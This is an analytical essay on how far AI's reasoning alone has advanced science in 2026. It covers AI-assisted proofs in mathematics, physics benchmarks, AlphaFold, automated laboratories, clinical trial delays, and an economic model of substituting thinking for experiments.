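Mathematics separates thinking from the other possible bottlenecks better than any laboratory science. Mathematicians need no instruments and don't have to wait for experiments. Nearly all the known results are in print, so anyone who can follow them has the same information as everyone else. Checking a proof is also usually much easier than finding it, especially if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Theoretical computer science and the parts of theoretical physics with settled equations have the same advantages.

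| Problem | Result in 2026 | What people contributed | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | Disproved, 19 July | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude | Direct calculation |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | Proved, October | Earlier work on the construction, and stronger tests of the result | Lean, and a committee of five experts |
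| Riemann hypothesis | Proved, 20 November | Alpöge worked with Claude | Lean and several independent checkers |
| Minimum spanning trees in linear time | Algorithm found, 23 November | Three computer scientists verified and simplified the AI's ideas | The three worked through the proof |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Disproved, 4 December | Mathematicians had developed the method behind one of two proofs | Lean, for the other proof |

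### A counterexample three lines long

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near a point. If the determinant isn't zero there, the map can be reversed near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map reverses the original everywhere. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates the problem to 1939, but *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) traces it to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus.

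Alpöge's counterexample, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it, turns *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, *f*₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0.

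Arno van den Essen has worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) reaches a counterexample using only very elementary mathematics. This is strong evidence that mathematicians had not lacked data or advanced theory. But he already knew that a counterexample existed and what one looked like, which makes the search much easier.

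*Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how knowing that one conjecture is false can help in finding a counterexample to another. Someone told ChatGPT that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether the related Gaussian moments conjecture might therefore have a small counterexample too. ChatGPT found one with four variables without further help, and Claude then found one with three. The Jacobian conjecture is still open for maps with two variables.

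### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A lucky search could in principle have found the Jacobian counterexample, but the Riemann hypothesis needed an argument covering infinitely many cases. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*⁻ˢ), for each prime number *p*, so the function contains information about how the primes are distributed. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2.

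As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, the hypothesis gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. That value is roughly the integral of 1/ln *t* from 2 to *x*, and for *x* above 2,657 the error is less than

√*x* ln *x* / 8π

For *x* equal to one trillion, this guarantees an error below about 1.1 million. The actual error is about 38,000, out of 37.6 billion primes. Computers had already checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but there could have been one among the zeros they hadn't checked.

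On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of Lean. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis existed only in the code. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts certified the proof as correct. They had compared Alpöge's theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had already vetted, and run the proof through several independently written checkers. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

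Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a guide to it with AI help, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The guide was 164 pages long one day after the announcement and 265 pages the next day. Even the longer version relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Alpöge is a number theorist, so the result doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

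### Checking the right theorem

In October, an OpenAI model proved that the full quantum version of Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. The theory, first written down in 1954, describes every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use it successfully with approximations and simulations, but nobody had proved that the full theory was well defined. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) describes the proof as the first step in one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each.

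OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of physicists and mathematicians. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which OpenAI's proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A computer could check whether the formal proof was valid, but people still had to decide exactly what it needed to prove, and their review took several weeks.

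The Poincaré result needed a simpler formal statement because one counterexample was enough. A four-dimensional sphere is the surface of a ball in five-dimensional space. In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that every space with certain basic properties of this sphere can be matched to it continuously, point by point. The smooth conjecture was that the matching could also be made smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³. The function is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is not, because its slope is vertical at zero.

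An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing an "exotic" sphere, which matches the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. To rule out every smooth match at once, the model showed that the two spheres differ in an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. The Lean proof covers one exotic sphere, but according to the accompanying papers, there are infinitely many.

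One of the model's two proofs follows a human research programme. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) explains that the proof uses "lasagna modules", an invariant that Kim Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich in a 2022 paper. These modules use Khovanov homology, which dates from around 2000. Nobody could have taken this route in 1982, however intelligent they were. Thinking was therefore the only thing missing from this proof for perhaps a few of the years the problem was open.

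### Attempts, speed and wide reading

All five cases show that mathematicians could make progress without new observations. But the AI systems may have succeeded through more attempts, greater speed or wider reading rather than more raw intelligence.

The number of attempts was sometimes very large. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, grouped into 372 families of results, after its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family solved one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it attempted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and that three of the papers without any have since been retracted because of a sign error.

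The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that in September OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. If every agent worked throughout, that amounts to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of uninterrupted work. Making many attempts can compensate for a low chance of success on each one. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The model would then need less insight, as long as a checker could pick out the correct answer.

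OpenAI's version of the problem also allowed an external force to act on the fluid. Mathematicians expect this version to be much easier than the one without a force, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had also been working on the problem with Alpöge, using OpenAI's software. Smithsonian magazine reports that Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on their drafts and got no answer, though he made no accusation. If it had been, less of the insight would have come from the model.

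A larger number of attempts explains some results better than others. According to 4 gravitons, few people worked on the existence of Yang–Mills theory because it seemed too difficult and not urgent enough to build a career on. More mathematicians of the same ability might have solved it years ago. Generations of mathematicians had already tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so more attempts of the same quality were less likely to succeed.

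Broad knowledge helped in at least one case. OpenAI's model proved a result about quantum games that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his own paper stopped and continues with techniques "probably known, in some collective fashion", to specialists in other areas. He couldn't yet see why anyone would have thought of the approach. The proof required good judgment in choosing the right techniques from so many, as well as stored knowledge of them.

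Some of the main ideas in OpenAI's October release seem to be new. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) classifies some as combinations of known ideas and others as new devices. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that grew out of a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who verified the proof considered it a novel breakthrough.

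### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

A physics test comes closer to separating better thinking from more thinking. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each of which a world expert could typically do in about a day or less. It gave each AI agent one run at each problem with web access and one without, and graded only the final answer.

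| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without it | Tokens written with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 0.9 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 7.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 5.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 23.0 million |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 9.7 million |

Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 per problem. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of them wrong, but the specialists later found subtle errors in their own solutions, and correcting these showed that Astra's answers were right.

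Astra solved 22 more problems than DeepSeek with web access, although DeepSeek wrote 25 times as much text. Web access helped DeepSeek solve only two more problems. So neither the amount of writing nor access to the literature explains most of Astra's lead. This is some of the most direct evidence that the quality of thinking matters when the tools and problems stay the same. But models also differ in how much physics they have memorised and how well they use search, and each problem was run only once, so some of the gap could be luck.

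Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends a published result using known techniques. They note that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. They report that, in their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when the original proves too hard, but acknowledge that they can't quantify this.

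People can supply that direction. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger, a Harvard physicist who had been unimpressed by earlier versions of ChatGPT, made a significant discovery with colleagues, using a more powerful version.

Models score lower on other tests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, asked five models to derive published results and to work out what would follow if the theoretical conditions changed. Without tools, the best scores were 68% on the first task and 74% on the second. With tools, four of the models completed more of the second set but still made conceptual errors and left out steps. Zhang and colleagues graded the parts of each answer, so they could catch bad reasoning behind a correct final number. Faulty reference solutions may also explain some of the difference in scores, since even the specialists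 in *TheoPhysEval* made mistakes.

### How much proofs change outside mathematics

Sceptics can accept all these results and reply that mathematics is the exception. Duraisamy already expected a far larger speedup in pure mathematics than in aviation. Success in a field where thinking is almost the only input doesn't show that thinking is the scarce input in biology. Sceptics can also point out that famous proofs rarely change anything outside mathematics.

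The 2026 results mostly support that second point. Physicists were already making accurate predictions with Yang–Mills theory, and The New York Times says the Navier–Stokes problem has no clear practical value.

The Riemann proof can be used in finding large primes, which encryption software needs, but it changes little even there. Alpöge also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which guarantees that a well-known test can identify a prime with certainty after about 2(ln *n*)² checks. For a 600-digit number, that is about 3.8 million checks. Software instead makes a few dozen random checks, and 40 would let a non-prime through less than once in 10²⁴ tries. Few users would want to wait almost 100,000 times as long to remove that risk.

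The result on minimum spanning trees is similar. Given a list of possible cables between towns and the cost of each, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set that connects every town. An algorithm for finding it runs in linear time if doubling the number of possible cables only about doubles the work. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cites a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song that gives the first linear-time algorithm without random choices. On his blog, Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". But in the 1990s computer scientists had found a linear-time algorithm that makes random choices, and by 2000 they had one without random choices that was so close to linear that the difference would be undetectable on any real network.

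But these examples are a biased sample. The problems became famous among mathematicians because they were deep and difficult, and engineers had long ago found ways to work without the answers. To learn how much advances in theory could help elsewhere, researchers would have to look at theoretical problems that are holding up practical work.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Physicist Teams with AI to Solve a Decades-old Physics Maze* describes how a physicist named Yin worked with AI to find an exact solution for a chain of particles whose interactions pull them in conflicting directions. The solution could explain how atomic layers stack in materials used in electronics. Experimenters might use it to choose materials, but they would still have to make and test them.

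It is also too early to judge the practical value of proofs that are only weeks or months old. Riemann's geometry of curved spaces had no use in physics for more than half a century, until Einstein needed it. If AI systems are as good at finding uses for mathematics as they are at proving theorems, such delays could become much shorter. But applications that depend on a new material or measurement will still have to wait for laboratory work.

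## What AI has done in the laboratory sciences and medicine

Researchers in biology, chemistry and medicine can rarely rely on argument alone, because they have to find out how cells, materials and patients behave. Both sides of the debate cite the best-known AI success in these fields, AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in 2020.

### Fifty years of measured proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape is hard. They have to make the protein, purify it and often get it to form crystals before they can study it with X-rays. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimates that one structure costs about $100,000 to $300,000 and takes months to years. Even a large American programme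 designed for efficiency obtained structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected.

Since the 1970s, biologists have deposited the protein structures they measure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold was trained on the structures released by April 2018. Mohnen and Gans count about 170,000 of these, while Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, count about 132,000 distinct ones. RCSB PDB's *Impact* uses an average of $100,000 per structure to value the archive. At that rate, measuring them all again would cost $13 billion to $17 billion.

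AlphaFold also relied on evidence from evolution. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes even where their amino acids differ. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do less harm when the other changes to match. Two positions that tend to change together across many species are therefore probably close together. AlphaFold combines many such clues with what it has learned from measured structures, then repeatedly refines its prediction. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes using several sequence databases, the largest covering 2.2 billion proteins. It reports that accuracy drops substantially when AlphaFold has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

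In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

### What the better method was worth

AlphaFold's competitors could use the same archive. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, said in a 2025 talk that its advantage came from research ideas rather than data or computing power (transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*). Ahdritz and colleagues had already tested how much those ideas contributed by rebuilding AlphaFold 2 and training it on random samples of the archive's structures.

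| System | Protein chains used in training | Accuracy (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First AlphaFold | Over 100,000 | 0.62 |
| Second AlphaFold's design | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| Second AlphaFold's design | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| Second AlphaFold's design | About 132,000 | 0.83 |

With 1,000 chains, the better design performed slightly better than the old one did with a hundred times as many. The comparison is rough because the two systems were tested on different proteins and the rebuilt versions could still use all the evolutionary sequences. It is still one of the clearest measurements of how far better inference can replace laboratory data.

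The archive already held 10,000 structures by about 2000, some twenty years before AlphaFold, but cheap DNA sequencing and better chips had to come first. The main protein databases held fewer than a million sequences in 2000, and training AlphaFold would have kept the fastest supercomputer of the time busy for years. The optimists are right that biologists could have learned much more from the structures they had, but even a brilliant method needed an enormous supply of measurements, as the sceptics argue.

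### What AlphaFold replaced and what it left unsolved

AlphaFold's public database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. At the recent growth rate of the archive of experimental structures, about 12,000 a year, solving them all by experiment would take about 17,000 years, and biologists would never have bothered to measure most of them. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, say it would have taken hundreds of millions of years, which is true only if one team solved them one at a time. The gain is clearer for human proteins, where decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*).

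AlphaFold's predictions seem to have led laboratories to measure more protein structures. Mohnen and Gans followed 530,495 proteins and compared those that AlphaFold predicts confidently with those it doesn't. They estimate that full AlphaFold coverage raised the number of new structures deposited for a protein by 41%, and follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive by 64%. First structures of proteins not yet in the archive did not increase. A good prediction makes it less useful to measure a protein's basic shape, but easier to study how the protein moves or binds to a drug.

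Mohnen and Gans also found fewer structures of entirely new types, which could leave later AI systems with less varied data. By contrast, Hassabis and colleagues cite an Innovation Growth Lab analysis (2025) suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more novel structures, and that these are more likely to differ from known ones. But early adopters may be unusually ambitious anyway. Mohnen and Gans tracked the same proteins before and after AlphaFold's release, so their method is better suited to identifying its effects.

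AlphaFold mainly predicts a single static shape for each protein. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that predicting how proteins move and what they do remains an open problem. Some proteins switch between very different shapes, and Schafer and Porter attribute some of AlphaFold's successes with these proteins to its training data (*AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, 2025).

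Drug designers also need to know how a small molecule attaches to a protein, which newer systems such as AlphaFold 3 try to predict. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four of these systems on 2,600 recent structures and found that the systems had largely memorised arrangements from their training data. A later system trained on over 25,000 more archive entries did no better on unfamiliar cases.

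*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) reports more encouraging results. AlphaFold 3 put 92% of 489 molecules in the right part of an enzyme, compared with 80% for older software, though this is an easier standard and the test covered only one enzyme. Škrinjar and colleagues attribute memorisation partly to scarce data but also call for better designs, so both more experiments and more thinking may be necessary.

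### Discoveries hidden in existing records

AlphaFold needed billions of dollars' worth of measurements, but in 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment from published papers alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recounts how he connected two sets of papers that had never been linked. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that blood is often more viscous than normal in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them.

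DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah later tested fish oil in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks and tried to trigger attacks with cold water. Among patients with no underlying disease, cold water no longer triggered attacks in five of the 11 who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. If fish oil had no effect, chance would put at least five of those six patients in the fish oil group about 12% of the time. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit. Swanson's reading had produced a promising idea, but confirming it would have taken a larger trial.

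AI can now search for such links on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave its Co-Scientist system a problem that his team had spent most of a decade solving. Within two days, the system produced as its top suggestion the team's unpublished answer, that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to reach new host species. The team had published part of this answer in 2023, when they reported that these bacteria's mobile DNA uses virus tails. Getting the suggestion earlier might have saved them years of wrong turns, but they would still have had to prove it.

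In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The copies searched for nearly 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The discovery needed no new samples because the information was already in the databases. But the discovery may have depended as much on the number of copies as on better thinking.

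It is also unclear how much Claude did on its own. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

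As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did. Finding out could take a long time, since biologists needed about 20 years to show by experiment that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses.

### Better diagnoses from the same tests

Doctors also have to decide which facts to gather and what they mean. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist doctors on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the doctors, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

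The case files contained enough information to avoid most of the doctors' mistakes on the hard cases, because the AI could reach the right answer from the same files. Some of its advantage probably came from stored knowledge, since a model trained on text about every speciality can draw on more of that knowledge than any generalist.

An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), separates reasoning from knowledge better. Nori, Daswani and colleagues first let an OpenAI model work alone. It got about 79% of the hard cases right and ordered tests costing about $7,850 per patient. They then used MAI-DxO to make the same model compare rival diagnoses, criticise its own plans and consider the price of each test. It got 80% right for about $2,400. The model's knowledge hadn't changed, so the savings came from better planning.

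Simulated cases leave out much of medicine. A real patient may forget a symptom, refuse a test or get worse while waiting for the result. In the 2025 version, a program generated plausible results for tests that the original doctors had never ordered. The patients in the hard cases were also all seriously ill. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 real patients had a rare disease, and that an AI detected 83% of such cases but wrongly suspected the disease in 2% of the other patients. It would find about eight of the ten sick people and raise about 200 false alarms. Only a trial in real clinics, not a simulation, can show whether patients live longer.

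### Laboratories that run themselves

An automated laboratory can carry out an AI's experiments and analyse the results. King dates the idea to Adam, a robot scientist that chose and performed its own experiments on yeast genes and made discoveries. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) describes several recent examples.

Ginkgo Bioworks connected its robots to an OpenAI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to find a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The agent tested more than 36,000 different reactions over several rounds and reduced the cost by 40% compared with a published benchmark. Ginkgo's staff still prepared and loaded the materials, and the main results were for a single fluorescent protein. The experiment didn't compare the agent with a simpler search program given the same number of reactions, so it can't show how much of the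 gain came from GPT-5's reasoning and how much from the number of tests.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes new solid materials. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the results, and an AI agent proposes what to try next. The laboratory completes this cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still set its goals, and when a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

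In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but outside chemists replied that it had made none. They argued that in many cases the software had predicted a crystal with two metals in a regular pattern, while the robots had probably made a known material in which the same metals were mixed at random. The automated analysis of the X-ray data was too crude to distinguish the two. The researchers later corrected the paper. Better interpretation would have prevented the mistake, so in this case the lab was limited more by judgment than by the number of experiments it could run.

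Robots can't do most laboratory work yet. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) reports that scientists use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, of which only a few hundred have been automated. An automated centrifuge can cost $80,000, compared with $2,000 for an ordinary one. Many procedures also depend on touch and on skills that people struggle to explain, such as positioning a mouse's head for brain surgery.

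Roboticists disagree about how long this will last. Michelle Lee, whose company builds laboratory robots, expects machines with full human dexterity in five to ten years, while Ken Goldberg of Berkeley says "We're not even close." Recent progress has surprised some experts. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence took three months to complete a set of tasks that included peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out. The designer of the tasks had expected some of them to take a year or more.

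Running a huge number of experiments doesn't guarantee useful results. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million a week, but in 2025 it abandoned one of its most advanced drugs, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, because early signs of benefit disappeared in longer follow-up. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, which builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited" rather than limited by the number of experiments. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Recursion's experience fits his view that quantity is not enough.

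### More ideas than anyone can test

Google DeepMind argues in *Conjecture Machines* that testing ideas has become the bottleneck, because AI has made ideas abundant while experiments remain slow and expensive. Automated laboratories will help, but the company concedes that they "cannot rush nature's clock", since cells still need time to grow.

In materials science, AI can predict new materials far faster than laboratories can make them. Kohli reports that DeepMind's program GNoME predicted 380,000 stable new materials, which he describes as equivalent to 800 years of scientific progress. At the A-Lab's claimed rate of 41 materials in 17 days, making them all would take about 430 years. But nobody needs to make them all, and a chemist looking for a better battery might need only the best 20, if the AI could identify them.

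The number of tests researchers need therefore depends on how well an AI can choose among its own ideas. If one idea in ten is right, they have to test ten on average to find a right one, compared with two and a half if four in ten are right.

In an encouraging example from DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked in human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. However, DeepMind chose which example to publicise, and if all five drugs had been equally promising, there would have been a 30% chance that both successes were among Co-Scientist's three.

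A larger test comes from the search for antibiotics. In 2020, researchers at MIT trained a model on about 2,300 molecules they had tested against bacteria, then used it to rank thousands of others. Of the 99 they tested from the top of the ranking, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with two of the 63 from the bottom, so the model saved them many tests. Their best find, halicin, also killed drug-resistant bacteria in mice, but it still isn't an approved antibiotic.

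### A vaccine designed in two days

Clinical trials are usually the slowest tests. Even in an emergency, design can account for little of the delay, as it did with Moderna's Covid vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine 342 days later.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing to test them in people | 63 |
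| Early human trials, before the large trial began | 133 |
| Large trial, until the first interim results | 112 |
| Full results, review and authorisation | 32 |

If an AI had designed the vaccine instantly, people would have had it two days sooner. But the design was so quick because researchers had done much of the thinking before the virus appeared. They had worked on related coronaviruses for years and had learned how to hold a key viral protein in the right shape.

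Most drugs take far longer. The trade group BIO (2021) analysed thousands of drug programmes in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*.

| Stage | Average length (years) | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly safety | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2, first evidence of benefit | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3, large trials | 3.3 | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 91% |
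| All stages | 10.5 | 8% |

Better thinking could help in this process without making any trial shorter. Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about eight reach patients. If researchers chose drugs well enough to double the success rate in phase 2, about 16 would, though patients would still wait about ten years for the first of them.

Genetic evidence can help predict some drug failures. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics already linked their target to the disease than if it did not. A better thinker could make more use of such evidence, but it exists only because researchers collected DNA and medical records from huge numbers of people.

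### Drugs that AI helped to design

The results for AI-designed drugs are promising but few. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 drugs had succeeded in phase 1 and four of ten in phase 2. If those rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18% of AI-designed drugs would reach patients instead of 8%. But the phase 2 figure is based on only ten drugs, so the true success rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%.

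The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the benefit.

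Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with the help of simulation software, has got further than rentosertib. In December 2025 Takeda reported that the drug had succeeded in two large phase 3 trials. It was less likely to fail than rentosertib, because another company already sold a psoriasis drug that acts on the same target. Its success shows that software can help design a good molecule, but is weaker evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease.

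Scientific American reports that Roche said AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster. If the work before human trials normally takes five years, that saves 15 months, which is useful but small compared with the ten years of trials and review that follow.

### Which delays come from biology

Teslo argues that regulation and laborious trials hold medicine back, which implies that much of this delay is unnecessary. Rentosertib illustrates why she might be right. Insilico gave it to the first volunteers in late 2021 and published the phase 2 results in June 2025, although each patient in that trial took it for only 12 weeks. The rest of the time went on earlier safety tests, finding patients, getting permission, analysing the data and publishing. Some of those steps were necessary, but the lungs' response to the drug didn't slow them down.

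Biology limited how fast the Covid vaccine trials could go. Volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus. Regulators also asked for about two months of safety follow-up after the second dose. Companies normally wait for one trial to succeed before they pay for the next, but the American government avoided such delays by paying for factories and large trials before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

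British researchers showed how much time simpler rules can save. The RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the plan. Hospital staff filled in short forms, and the researchers followed patients partly through existing health records. By mid-June they had compared about 2,100 patients who received dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with 4,300 who didn't. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the patients given dexamethasone had died, compared with 25.7% of the others. The researchers had to follow each patient for 28 days, and the whole trial took about three months. Recruitment was unusually easy because hospitals were full of suitable patients.

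None of these savings required a more intelligent drug designer. An AI could help with the paperwork and find suitable patients, but it couldn't change the rules or pay for a trial. If such delays make up most of the ten years, reforming trials could speed up medicine more than better thinking, as Teslo argues.

Regulation and biology are sometimes hard to separate, because regulators may require a long trial to detect harm that appears slowly. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken it for over 18 months, a danger that a shorter trial would have missed.

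## Economic models and the case of AI research itself

Simpler rules could save years in medicine, but researchers would still need trials. Economists have a standard method for working out how far machines can replace workers, and they can use it to work out the extent to which more thinking could make up for a shortage of experiments.

### A thousand times as much thinking

Let *L* be the amount of thinking that goes into research, *K* the amount of experimenting, and *Y* the resulting rate of progress. In a widely used model,

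*Y* = (0.5*L*<sup>*r*</sup> + 0.5*K*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>1/*r*</sup>

The exponent *r* (not the *r* of the hundred-day project) determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − *r*). If the elasticity is zero, progress depends only on the scarcer input, as it would if every experiment needed exactly one day of thought and more thought were useless. The higher the elasticity, the more easily thinking can replace experiments. At an elasticity of 1, *r* is zero and the formula is undefined, so economists use the value it approaches as *r* nears zero, √(*LK*).

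If *L* and *K* both start at 1, so does *Y*. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes as thinking increases.

| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking, and each experiment yields three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 55 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 278 |

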